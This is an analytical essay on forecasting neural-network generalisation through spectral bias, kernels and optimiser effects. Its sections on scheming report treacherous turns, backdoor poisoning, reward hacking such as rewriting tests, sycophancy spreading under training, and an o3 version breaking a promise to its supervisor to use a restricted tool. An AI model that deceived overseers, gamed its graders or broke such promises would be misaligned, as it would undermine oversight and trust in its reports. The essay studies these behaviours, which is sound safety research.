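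Removing one bias can create another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against a reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token in the reply. The replies got shorter, as intended, but they also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. When the model was trained without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty was responsible.

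A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose training raises the reward while a second penalty, of strength $\beta$, keeps the model close to its original behaviour. The best policy then multiplies the original probability of each reply by $e^{\text{reward}/\beta}$. Measure length and confidence in standard deviations, let both follow bell curves in the original model's replies, and let their correlation be $\rho$. Subtracting $c$ times the length from the reward changes the averages by

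$$\text{length: } -\frac{c}{\beta},\qquad \text{confidence: } -\frac{c\,\rho}{\beta}.$$

If longer replies tend to hedge more, $\rho$ is negative. With $\rho=-0.3$ and $c/\beta=2$, length falls by 2 standard deviations and confidence rises by 0.6. A developer could estimate $\rho$ from the original model's replies and predict the direction of the side effect before training, but only for features someone thought to measure.

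Developers usually check a correction by running the corrected reward model on a fixed set of replies and seeing whether length still affects the scores. This check would miss the problem. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on such a set can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or overcorrects, even if the true quality of every reply is known. The language model's replies change during training, and the new ones may exploit a bias that hardly mattered on the old ones. Checking the trained language model's replies for several biases at once can distinguish these outcomes. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections, and none came with enough evidence to do so.

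### Which of these errors can be placed in advance

For a forecaster, the main difference between these cases is how much has to be known beforehand. The supplier's records might contain any of the following flaws:

| Flaw in the records | Forecast | What the forecaster must know |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks set the cut-off too high | Errors around the cut-off, early in training and for good | The correct cut-off |
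| Clerks make random slips | Few errors at first, then errors near the slips, soonest where data are dense | Only that the slips are random |
| All drum orders come from one customer | Errors where the two rules disagree, such as drums for anyone else | Both rules, and how easily the network can extract each |

A wrong cut-off is the easiest error to locate but the least useful to forecast, because a supplier who knew the correct cut-off would simply fix the marks. The forecast does show that stopping training early won't help. When the marks contain random errors, the theory predicts the timing well even if nobody knows which marks are wrong.

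A forecast could be most useful when the training records are ambiguous. Current theories can usually predict which rule a network will learn when one is much simpler or more available than the other, as with a single straight boundary against seven alternating bands. They are much less reliable when the choice is between "go right" and "go to the wall". But the supplier can find the dangerous inputs without knowing which rule the network will learn. Writing down both rules shows that they disagree about drums ordered by new customers, and adding correctly marked orders of that kind would remove the ambiguity. This method can't identify the dangerous inputs for a rule that nobody has thought of, and current theories can't yet do so either.

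## Whether deceptive behaviour counts as a high-frequency function

A model that always behaves well and a model that behaves well only during tests can give identical answers throughout training, in which case inductive bias determines which one developers get. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) argued that spectral bias favours the model that always behaves well. This is probably the best-known attempt to draw a safety conclusion from spectral bias.

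### The argument

Belrose and Pope were answering AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith's report on scheming. One argument in that report is based on the number of possible goals. Many goals would give a model reason to play along during training and pursue its own ends later, but only a few specific goals would make it behave well for the right reasons. Other things equal, training should therefore produce a schemer.

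Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would rule out ordinary machine learning. Their example is a network trained on 992 of 100 million possible addition problems. Nearly all the functions that fit those 992 problems get most other sums wrong, yet such networks do learn to add new numbers. They also cite an experiment in which researchers trained networks to fit the training data but fail on other examples. These networks scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing gives 50%, while an ordinary training run reached 98.5%. Bad solutions therefore exist, often close to good ones, but gradient descent doesn't normally find them.

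If counting settles nothing, the outcome depends on which functions networks prefer. The post gives the argument from frequency in two sentences, which amount to this:

1. Networks are biased towards low-frequency functions.
2. A scheming model has to change its behaviour dramatically when subtle cues indicate that it is outside a test environment and could escape. (Safety researchers call this a treacherous turn.)
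3. A function whose output changes dramatically in response to a subtle change of input is a high-frequency function.
4. Training is therefore unlikely to produce a scheming model by default.

Belrose and Pope leave the third step unstated. They present the argument as a brief sketch and promise a fuller treatment of inductive bias in a later post. They put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, but they base that figure mainly on rejecting the counting argument.

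Unlike most arguments about scheming, the sketch starts from a property that researchers have derived and measured in real networks. It is also right about one important case, where a network represents a test and a real situation almost identically. Training the network to behave well in the test will then make it behave well in the real situation too.

### How firmly networks avoid high frequencies

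Spectral bias mostly delays the learning of high frequencies, and its strength depends on the architecture. With enough training, networks do learn sharp changes that the training signal rewards. For example, Fridovich-Keil's image classifiers learned sharp changes between classes.

*QAPR 4: Inductive biases*, Quintin Pope's October 2022 review of research on inductive bias, discusses work in which researchers removed the frequency bias from deep networks. The networks still did well on some tasks, and sometimes did better, which surprised Pope. He wished that someone would repeat the experiment with a language model.

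Developers can also train language models to behave differently under different conditions. This shows that models can learn such functions, but Belrose and Pope were asking whether training produces a treacherous turn when nobody trains for it.

### A jump in one representation is a slope in another

The unstated third step is the weakest. Inserting the word "not" into a question can reverse the correct answer, and moving one pawn can change the best move in a chess game. Language models often handle such changes correctly, so training evidently does not reliably prevent a model from responding dramatically to a small change in the text.

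The reason is that frequency depends on how a network represents its inputs. Suppose one raw input $x$ runs from 0 to 1, and situations below 0.5 are tests. A treacherous model misbehaves with probability

$$m(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-100(x-0.5)}}.$$

Now suppose an earlier layer of the network already computes a feature $p$, the chance that the situation is real, and that $p$ follows the same curve:

| Raw input $x$ | Feature $p$ (chance that the situation is real) | Chance of misbehaving |
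|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.52 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.54 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

As a function of $x$, the behaviour flips within 8% of the range and its slope reaches 25, but as a function of $p$ it is a straight line with a slope of 1. The later layers only need to learn to misbehave in proportion to $p$, which is a very low-frequency rule. Rahaman and colleagues' flower-shaped data showed the same dependence on coordinates.

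The steepness is still present in $p$, which is itself a steep function of $x$ that the network had to learn at some point. But the network might have learned $p$ for an unrelated reason. For example, a model that predicts text does better if it can tell an exam question from a genuine request for help. Belrose and Pope's argument would then apply to learning $p$, and the network would already have learned $p$ when the question of scheming arose.

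How easily the last step follows depends on the feature's availability. Hermann and colleagues varied availability by changing the feature's scale. For an output of the form $f=wz$, where $z$ is the feature and $w$ is the only weight still being trained, the neural tangent kernel is $K(z,z')=zz'$. Making the feature's values ten times as large therefore makes the kernel's eigenvalue 100 times as large, so at the same learning rate the network learns a rule based on that feature 100 times as fast.

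The closest thing to a direct measurement comes from security research. In *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied BERT, an older language model, on film reviews, some of which contained a planted cue for a fixed response. They measured the frequency of the mapping from BERT's input embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words) to its output. On reviews with the cue, the mapping was almost entirely low-frequency throughout training, with a high-frequency share typically about a hundredth of that on ordinary reviews. BERT also learned the response to the cue faster than it learned to judge the reviews.

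This result counts against Belrose and Pope's argument, but it is less decisive than it looks. A response that is the same whenever the cue appears is nearly constant on those inputs, so a low frequency is expected. Wu and colleagues analysed inputs with and without the cue separately, so their figures leave out the jump between the two, which is what the argument about treacherous turns concerns. The speed of learning is better evidence, because BERT had to learn that jump as well. However, the cue was conspicuous and the training labels rewarded the response to it, whereas a scheming model would have to pick up subtle signs that the labels did not identify.

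### A turn outside the training data

A model may never have a real opportunity to escape during training. If so, its training includes no example of what it should do with one, and its behaviour when it has one is extrapolated from other situations.

A preference for low-frequency functions doesn't guarantee that good behaviour continues far outside the training range. Suppose good behaviour scores 1, bad behaviour scores $-1$, and all the training inputs lie between $-1$ and 1. The function $\cos(\pi x/20)$ has a period 20 times the width of the training range, so it is low-frequency by any ordinary standard. It stays above 0.98 on that range and so fits a training signal of 1 almost perfectly, but it falls to 0 at $x=10$ and to $-1$ at $x=20$.

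The argument therefore holds only if real situations closely resemble the tests. Belrose and Pope assume this when they speak of subtle cues, and the assumption is reasonable for a well-disguised test. It is less reasonable for a model that developers train on short exercises and then leave in charge of a company's servers for months, because the model can notice that difference without any subtle cue.

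### Deception in the language of kernels

Some of these problems were visible before the argument appeared. *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* (2022), a post from a training programme for alignment researchers, asked whether kernel theory could predict cases like the coin agent, where the training data fit two goals equally well. Its method treats a very wide network as a probability distribution over functions. For a list of labels $y$ on a set of inputs,

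$$\log P(y)=-\frac12\,y^{\mathsf T}K^{-1}y+\text{constant}=-\frac12\sum_i\frac{c_i^2}{\lambda_i}+\text{constant},$$

where $c_i$ is the amount of eigenvector $i$ in the labels and $\lambda_i$ is its eigenvalue. Labels built from patterns with small eigenvalues are improbable. To predict how the network will generalise, one keeps the training labels fixed, tries different labels for the new inputs and picks the most probable.

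The formula lets us state Belrose and Pope's claim exactly. Take one test prompt and one real prompt, with good behaviour labelled 1 and bad behaviour $-1$. Let the kernel be 2 between each prompt and itself, and $k$ between the two prompts. Good behaviour on both has an eigenvalue of $2+k$, and a treacherous turn has one of $2-k$.

| Kernel $k$ between the prompts | Odds of good behaviour on both against a turn | Share of a correction on the test prompt that carries over |
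|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | about 17,000 to 1 | 95% |
| 1 | about 2 to 1 | 50% |
| 0 | even | none |

A turn to deception is extremely unlikely if the network treats the test prompt and the real one as nearly the same. If it treats them as unrelated, training on tests has no effect on real situations, and a turn is as likely as not. The dispute is about the size of $k$, the similarity between the two prompts, in a real language model, and nobody can determine that from the prompts' wording.

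*Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* concludes, discouragingly for alignment, that although the theory defines simplicity precisely, it is "really hard" to express an abstract property, such as whether a network is deceptive, in terms of the kernel's eigenfunctions. In the paper's small example, most of these eigenfunctions were sine waves. The authors hoped that later work would overcome the problem, perhaps by proving that a network is very unlikely to learn certain kinds of search algorithm.

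In the comments, one of the authors reported trouble with a much easier task. The author had trained a three-layer ReLU network on five data points, and the learned curve had two slightly odd bumps. At one bump, the kernel correctly favoured a higher value, but it kept favouring higher values up to about 3, where the trained network had no spike. At the other, it strongly favoured a value in the wrong direction. The author was "deeply confused" and suspected a misunderstanding of the theory or a mistake in the code.

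A mistake seems the more likely explanation, because the most probable value and the trained network's output should be equal in the limit of infinite width, and other one-dimensional tests of kernel theory have gone much better. Still, the method failed on five points when used by people who had just written a guide to it, so it was far from being able to predict deception.

Another commenter objected that a fixed kernel can't account for feature learning. *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features* makes the same objection. One of the authors replied that a theory could predict how a network generalises without describing its features. That may be true in general, but features matter a great deal here because a kernel computed from random starting weights has no feature like "am I being tested". It could therefore make a treacherous turn look far less probable than it would be for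 a model that had learned that feature.

Pope made the same complaint about abstraction in a 2022 review, writing that it was very hard to use the kernel, or any mathematical formalism, to discuss biases towards high-level concepts such as deception. He noted that functions are easy to rank by frequency but not by "how much learning them inclines the network towards liking geese". The 2024 post draws conclusions about scheming from function frequency without explaining how the two are related.

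### Rival arguments from short descriptions

The opposing arguments are no more rigorous than this one. According to one of them, schemers are simpler than honest models because almost any goal will motivate a schemer to play along during training. A schemer's goal can therefore be very short to describe, whereas an honest model needs the particular goals its developers had in mind.

Belrose and Pope object that a function with a short description is likely to be learned only if the description language gives short codes to functions that training is likely to find. In that case "simple" just means "likely", and the argument is circular. Parity is a counterexample to any easy link between short descriptions and likelihood, since a one-line program can compute it but networks struggle to learn it.

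The argument from short descriptions and the argument from frequency have the same defect, because the length of a description depends on the language and the frequency of a function depends on the representation. For example, "approve sealed drums" is a short rule in a language with a word for drums and a long rule in one with terms only for litres. Anyone who accepts the argument from short descriptions therefore can't consistently dismiss the argument from frequency as too vague, though this doesn't show that either argument is sound.

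Steven Byrnes defended a version of the simplicity argument in the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. He argued that counting and simplicity amount to the same thing, because a goal that takes fewer bits to specify leaves more bits free to vary, so more programs implement it. Counting done this way doesn't predict that networks will fail to generalise. He also granted that deception takes extra computation, since the model has to keep track of both the truth and its cover story, and that this counts against scheming in weak models. But he thinks discussions of powerful AI already assume a model that can plan and deceive, so it no longer matters how unlikely the model was to acquire those abilities.

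Byrnes's last point also counts against the argument from frequency. If a model can already recognise tests and work out what its overseers want to see, it has learned most of the sharp distinctions that a treacherous turn requires, so the bias against learning them comes too late to help. Whether training connects those abilities to a harmful goal could still matter, but that is a different question from whether the turn requires a sharp change in behaviour.

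In later comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Belrose said that "simple" did not refer to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function, and mentioned ongoing research into the sense in which networks favour simple functions. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, which Belrose and Pope wrote with others, describes an experiment in which the researchers edited examples of one class so that their simplest statistics matched those of another. Early in training, networks classified the edited examples as members of the other class. This is good evidence that networks learn simple statistics first, but it doesn't bear on whether a treacherous turn is simple.

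Other arguments against scheming rely on different inductive biases. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* points out that DeepSeek's R1 models, which reason in writing, showed no sign of scheming in their normal training environments. It attributes this partly to pretraining on human text, which makes a helpful agent with a secret plan an unlikely character for a model to imitate. This argument doesn't require a treacherous turn to be high-frequency.

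### Measuring the frequency of a turn

Researchers could test the argument by measuring how sharp a treacherous turn is in a pretrained model's own feature space. They would collect pairs of prompts that match as closely as possible, except that one is a test and the other is real. They would label each prompt with what an honest model would do and what a treacherous one would do, compute the kernel from the model's current weights, and compare the two sets of labels using the formula above.

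The scores would mean little without comparisons. One could be a conditional rule that models learn easily, such as replying in the language of the question. Another could be an arbitrary rule that switches behaviour on a random half of the prompts. If the turn scored close to the arbitrary rule, that would support Belrose and Pope's claim that networks avoid it as a high-frequency function. If it scored close to the language rule, their claim would be wrong for that model.

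The formula needs only a list of outputs, so this approach avoids having to express "deceptive" as a sum of sine waves. The hard part is then writing the list, because a forecaster would have to guess which situations a scheming model would treat as real opportunities and what it would do in them.

Pope proposed something similar in 2022. He expected pretraining to have reshaped the kernels of language models so that meaningful behaviours were easier to learn, and he suggested studying those kernels to connect the theory with deception and power-seeking. He thought rough estimates might be enough, because earlier research had found that the kernel can rank tasks by how easily a network learns them even when it predicts the network's overall performance badly. He knew of no paper that had estimated the kernel of a trained language model, and he expected doing so to be very difficult.

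The amount of computation may now be less of an obstacle. *Efficient Analysis of the Distilled Neural Tangent Kernel* (2026) describes a method that replaces the dataset with a much smaller synthetic one and compresses the gradients. This cuts the computation by a factor of up to 100,000 while preserving the kernel's structure and predictive performance.

Even a measurement that was accurate and easy to make would apply only to the model at the time of measurement. Kernels adapt to the training labels, so a steep change in the function could become gentler during fine-tuning if the model learned to represent tests more distinctly. Researchers would have to repeat the measurement during training and check whether the behaviours ranked as easy to learn were the ones that appeared.

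## What pretraining, optimisers and reinforcement learning change

The theories of smoothness and simplicity mostly describe a network that starts from random weights, learns by plain gradient descent and trains on a fixed set of examples. A large language model, by contrast, has already trained on a large part of the internet by the time developers teach it to follow instructions. Its optimiser also rescales the gradient before using it, and in reinforcement learning the model learns from replies it generates itself.

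### The kernel of a pretrained model

Nothing in the definition of the neural tangent kernel requires random weights. Researchers can compute it at the parameters of a pretrained model, where it measures how far a correction on one prompt carries over to another. Ren and Sutherland published a formula for this in 2024, which *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) restates. Let $\pi(\cdot\mid x)$ be the probabilities a model gives to each possible next token after prompt $x$. One training step on $x$, with correct token $y$ and learning rate $\eta$, changes the log-probabilities after another prompt $x'$ by about

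$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid x')\approx-\eta\,\mathcal A(x')\,\mathcal K(x',x)\,\mathcal G(x,y).$$

$\mathcal G$ is the error on the training prompt. With the usual loss, it is the list of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the correct token's entry. $\mathcal K$ is the kernel, which converts that error into changes in the tokens' scores after $x'$. $\mathcal A$ accounts for probabilities having to sum to 1, so that raising one token's score lowers the probability of the others.

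Suppose the solvent supplier fine-tunes a language model to answer order forms with "approve" or "refuse". The model gives the correct answer, "approve", a probability of 20% on a regular customer's form for a sealed drum, and 10% on a new customer's form for the same drum. The learning rate is 0.1, and the kernel between the two forms is 1 for matching tokens and 0 otherwise. One training step on the first form then raises the probability of "approve" on the second from 10% to 11.5%. If the kernel for matching tokens were 0.1, the probability would rise only to 10.1%.

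*Discern Truth from Falsehood* applies the formula to over-refusal, where a model that has learned to refuse harmful requests also refuses harmless ones. If the kernel between a harmful prompt and a harmless one is large, training the model to refuse the first also trains it to refuse the second. The paper analyses only the first token of a reply, because the formula directly covers only a single token and each later token's input includes the tokens before it.

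The formula also describes only one training step, so it can forecast a whole run only if the kernel barely changes during that run. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) found the kernel relatively stable throughout training in an example with handwritten digits, but said that extending the framework to language models is not straightforward.

In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023) tested whether fine-tuning shows "kernel behaviour" on 14 language tasks. They define this as each step changing the output almost linearly in the parameters, while the gradients stay close to their values before fine-tuning. They had some reason to expect it, because Wei and colleagues (2022) had found that regression with a pretrained model's kernel came within six percentage points of real fine-tuning on several image tasks.

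For language, the result depended on the prompt. To classify a film review, developers can attach a new output layer to the model or add a phrase such as "It was ___" and let the model fill in "great" or "terrible". The kernel did well only with the added phrase, and it could then often describe the path of fine-tuning too. Malladi and colleagues plausibly suggest that, with a suitable prompt, the pretrained model can already almost do the task, so its errors are small, its parameters move little and its gradients stay nearly the same.

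Even with a prompt, fine-tuning did not always show kernel behaviour. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, therefore enforce it by adding a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$, which pulls the parameters $\theta$ back towards their pretrained values $\theta_0$. They prove that after training time $t$ the parameters have moved by at most a constant times

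$$\frac{1-e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda}.$$

Without the penalty, the limit on movement is the same constant times $t$. At $t=10$ with $\lambda=1$, the penalty cuts that limit to a tenth. But the limit on the gap between the outputs of the real model and its linear approximation still grows with training time, in proportion to $t$ with the penalty and $t^2$ without it. A long run can therefore drift away from the fixed kernel even with the penalty, and a very strong penalty can stop the model from learning the task.

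Rahimi Afzal and colleagues use the kernel to forecast, before fine-tuning starts, how well a model will adapt. They study LoRA, an efficient method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. When the linear approximation is good, they find that the kernel's eigenvalues correlate strongly with how well the model adapts. The forecast is useful for deciding which layers to train, but it covers overall performance and doesn't show which prompts the model will get wrong.

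### When the kernel moves

In longer training, the network's features change and the kernel changes with them. A small model shows what this can do to the order of learning. Let its output be

$$f(x)=\sum_i u_iw_i\,z_i(x),$$

where the $z_i$ are uncorrelated patterns in the input with variances $v_i$, and the correct coefficient on every pattern is 1. Call $s_i=u_iw_i$ the strength of pattern $i$. If $u_i$ and $w_i$ start out equal, gradient descent with small steps gives

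$$\frac{ds_i}{dt}=2v_i\,s_i(1-s_i).$$

The kernel's eigenvalue for pattern $i$ is $2v_is_i$, which grows as the network learns the pattern. Learning therefore speeds up, at least until the network has nearly learned the pattern.

Now compare a pattern that is prominent in the new data but almost absent from the pretrained model with one that is faint in the data but familiar:

| | Prominent, unfamiliar | Faint, familiar |
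|---|---|---|
| Variance in the data | 1 | 0.1 |
| Starting strength | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Starting eigenvalue | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| Time to reach half strength if the kernel stayed fixed | 346 | 64 |
| Actual time to reach half strength | 3.5 | 15 |

The network learns the unfamiliar pattern first, about four times as fast as the familiar one, because the unfamiliar pattern's eigenvalue grows so quickly, although the starting kernel predicts that the familiar pattern will be learned first, about five times as fast.

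If every pattern started with the same strength, the two rankings would agree. Karkada and colleagues could still predict the ranking in networks that learn features, perhaps because those networks started from random weights. Pretraining presumably gives some patterns a much higher starting strength, so the predicted ranking is less reliable in a language model, and the predicted times are even less reliable.

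Earlier training also shapes what reinforcement learning produces. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on one or more tasks in sequence, using over 100 pipelines, and tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They point to salient features as a driver of the results. This fits the finding by Hermann and colleagues that networks rely on the features that are easiest to extract. However, a forecaster can't judge what is salient to a pretrained model from the input alone.

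### Adam and Muon

The usual algorithm for training language models is Adam, which divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient. Early in training, with a small learning rate, this comes close to moving every parameter by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Malladi and colleagues derived the kernel for this case:

$$K_{\text{sign}}(x,x')=\nabla f(x)\cdot\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla f(x')\bigr).$$

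The straight-line model $f(x)=ax+b$ shows the difference. Its gradient is $(x,1)$. Suppose again that the output is 1 too high at $x'=2$ and the learning rate is 0.1:

| Input | Change under plain gradient descent | Change under the sign rule |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | −0.05 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| 3 | −0.7 | −0.4 |

If the output were only 0.01 too high, the changes under plain gradient descent would be a hundred times smaller, while those under the sign rule would stay the same.

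The sign kernel also isn't symmetric. A correction at 2 lowers the output at 3 by 0.4, but a correction at 3 lowers the output at 2 by 0.3. The earlier theory relied on symmetry to split errors into patterns that shrink independently. Malladi and colleagues found the asymmetric kernel awkward enough that they also tried a symmetric substitute. The problem is worse for later training, where they cite a proof by Littwin and Yang that no kernel describes Adam in general when batches are large.

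A calculation with two weights suggests that Adam can help a model learn rare patterns, depending on how the network stores them. Suppose a common pattern has an eigenvalue of 1, a rare one has an eigenvalue of 0.01, and the network starts with an error of 1 in each. If each pattern has its own weight, plain gradient descent learns the rare one 100 times more slowly. The sign rule, a simplified form of Adam, moves both weights at the same speed, so it learns both patterns in the same time.

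If instead the common pattern depends on the sum of the two weights and the rare one on their difference, the common pattern determines both signs. The weights then move in step and their difference doesn't change, so the network learns none of the rare pattern until the common error has shrunk to a hundredth of the rare one. Plain gradient descent would have learned 4% to 5% of the rare pattern by the time the common error was that small. Once the sign rule starts learning the rare pattern, it does so quickly.

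Muon, a newer optimiser, avoids this dependence on individual weights. It treats the update to a whole weight matrix as a sum of independent directions and gives them all roughly equal strength. In an idealised case where a common and a rare pattern occupy separate directions, it learns both at about the same rate, even when both directions involve every weight. A forecaster who used the eigenvalues from plain gradient descent would then badly overestimate how long the supplier's model ignores the drum exception. Muon would also speed up learning of the weak patterns produced by the clerks' slips, so early stopping would probably give less protection against them.

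### When the model produces its own data

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes replies, a grader scores them and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. The next batch of replies comes from the changed model, so nobody can write down the training set beforehand.

Behaviours that the grader ignores can spread too. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation from evolutionary biology. Let $s(x,a)$ measure how much of a trait, such as flattery, appears in reply $a$ to prompt $x$. Let $T_t$ be the trait's average level at step $t$, and let $\omega_t$ be the factor by which a training step multiplies the probability of a given reply. The factors average 1, so

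$$\Delta T_t=\mathbb E[\omega_ts]-\mathbb E[s]=\operatorname{Cov}(\omega_t,s).$$

This is the Price equation for a trait measured from the reply alone. The equation needs a second term for traits measured inside the network, because an update can change the score that the same reply gets.

Imagine a model that answers questions containing a user's guess, where the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct:

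| Reply | Share before the step | Factor | Share after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, agrees with the user | 30% | 1.1 | 33% |
| Correct, disagrees | 20% | 1.1 | 22% |
| Wrong, agrees with the user | 10% | 0.9 | 9% |
| Wrong, disagrees | 40% | 0.9 | 36% |

Agreement rises from 40% to 42%, although nobody rewarded it. If training continued until every answer was correct and treated all correct replies alike, agreement would reach 60%, which was its rate among correct replies at the start.

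Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. They trained it on multiple-choice arithmetic using GRPO, a method that samples a group of replies to each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. Each question came with a hint from "another person", which was correct between 10% and 90% of the time depending on the run. To measure sycophancy, they gave the model 512 test questions with two different wrong hints each and checked how far its answers followed the hint. The equation's estimates closely tracked the measured change in sycophancy over 100 updates.

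This confirms that the estimates work on samples from a real model, but it is not an advance prediction, because computing $\omega_t$ requires the model *after* the update. Before the update, a forecaster has to guess $\omega_t$ from the reward. If each step multiplied a reply's probability by 1 plus $c$ times its reward minus the average reward, the change in the trait would be $c$ times the covariance between reward and trait, which developers could estimate from the original model's replies. In a real network, a step on one prompt also changes the replies to others, so the guess has to include the pretrained kernel.

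The equation does not cover a behaviour that never appears. Each of Soubki and colleagues' runs produced 12,800 training replies. A trick that the model tries once in a thousand replies would appear about 13 times in such a run, while one that it tries once in a million would almost certainly not appear. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports a threshold of this kind for agents that should change course after their own failures. With too little observed success, the model kept its prior habits, but above the threshold it learned the new behaviour and generalised it across rules. One formula fitted all thirteen training recipes in the study and could predict the result of a recipe that lay between the others. It failed on lower learning rates and new model sizes, so it would be of little use to a developer planning a larger run.

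In commercial-scale training, the reward can change during the run. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents the training of a language model for tasks such as programming and web search, describes a judge that checked for reward hacking, such as the model rewriting the tests its program had to pass. The developers updated the judge's instructions during the run as the model found new hacks. On competitive programming, the model reliably solved about 10% of the problems at the beginning and 70% at the end. Under GRPO-style training, a problem gives no signal if all attempts fail or all succeed, so the problems that shaped the model late in the run were probably quite different from those that shaped it early.

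### Does varied training favour reward-seeking?

A model trained by reinforcement learning might do what the reward was meant to encourage, or it might work out what the grader will reward and do that. Researchers call the second disposition reward-seeking. The two can produce the same behaviour in training, as "get the coin" and "go right" did for the coin agent.

In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce trait selection decomposition, a framework for measuring why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It measures how much each training pressure changes how often a trait occurs. They verified the framework on several training pipelines and models.

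An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, makes a prediction about reward-seeking in particular, namely that more varied training makes it more likely. A toy calculation shows how a fixed training budget could contribute to this. Suppose developers divide 1,000 training steps evenly among several environments. A trick specific to one environment reaches a skill of $1-e^{-m/20}$ after $m$ steps there. A general strategy is ten times harder to learn, but steps in every environment count towards it:

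| Environments | Steps in each | Skill of a specific trick | Skill of the general strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | practically 100% | 99.3% |
| 20 | 50 | 92% | 99.3% |
| 100 | 10 | 39% | 99.3% |

If every environment got 1,000 steps of its own, the specific tricks would work almost perfectly in all of them, and the general strategy would lose most of its advantage.

*Physics of RL* derives its prediction from a more detailed toy model. The toy model classifies each attempt at a task as reward-seeking or not, and tracks how often the trained model seeks reward, how well it performs with and without reward-seeking, and how much each of these transfers between environments. If reward-seeking helps on average and transfers at least as well as other skills, it eventually dominates once training is varied enough. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs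 to dominate. On a plot of initial frequency against number of environments, with both axes logarithmic, the boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line. The post acknowledges that several assumptions are unrealistic. For instance, it assumes that when the trained model gets better at a task without thinking about reward, it gains no skill it can use when it does think about reward.

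One commenter pointed out that arithmetic also generalises well and has nothing to do with reward-seeking. I think this is the most important gap in the prediction. Variety should favour broad strategies over narrow ones, but "read the instructions carefully" is also a broad strategy. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* likewise treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that would do about equally well in training, and adds that none of them is certain to arise.

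There is some direct evidence from a large model. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents such as news articles and textbooks. In one set, graders reward a certain coding style and the company's leadership prefers the opposite style. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. The measure is

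$$\text{grader gap}=\text{rate of the style when the grader likes it}-\text{rate when the leadership likes it}.$$

If the copies used the style 80% and 30% of the time, the gap would be 50 percentage points. A model that just had a general tendency to use the style would use it equally often in both cases, so its gap would be zero. Højmark and colleagues repeated the test with users and with a fictional EU law in place of the leadership.

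The gap tended to grow from the early versions to the late ones. It stayed fairly flat and close to zero when the documents set two authorities other than the grader against each other. The same growth appeared in a test of honesty, in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then could finish the task only by using it. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded, and this belief affected the early version much less.

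The measure also passed a check on models that had learned to exploit their rewards. Redwood Research had trained a copy of the open model gpt-oss-120b to do this, and its gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less in a second model, which had learned the habit less strongly.

These results support the idea that reinforcement learning can select for reward-seeking, but they come from a single run and don't test the role of variety. In a small replication, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. The two runs may have differed in the amount or variety of training, or in the starting model. A forecaster would have needed to measure these factors first to predict which run would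 produce a reward-seeker.

### Errors that change from run to run

Even a perfect theory of inductive bias would leave out chance. Imagine training the same model many times with different random seeds. At any input, the average squared error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb E\bigl[(\hat f(x)-f^*(x))^2\bigr]=\underbrace{\bigl(\mathbb E[\hat f(x)]-f^*(x)\bigr)^2}_{\text{bias}^2}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}[\hat f(x)]}_{\text{variance}}.$$

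Bias is the error that training runs share, and variance is the error that differs between them. A theory of inductive bias can predict where the shared error will occur, but for variance it can at best predict how much the runs will disagree.

This puts a ceiling on any forecast. Compare two training methods whose models both fail on 30% of prompts:

| | Every run fails on the same 30% of prompts | Each run fails on a random 30% of prompts |
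|---|---|---|
| Share of the squared error due to bias | 100% | 30% |
| Best possible Brier score | 0 | 0.21 |
| Best possible AUROC | 1 | 0.5 |

In the second case, the best forecast is "30%" for every prompt, and nobody can do better by understanding the model more deeply.

A finished language model adds another source of randomness, because it usually picks its words at random and can answer the same prompt differently each time, as Kelly and colleagues saw on easy questions. Developers can measure this variance by repeating the prompt, which takes far less compute than retraining the model to measure variance between training runs.

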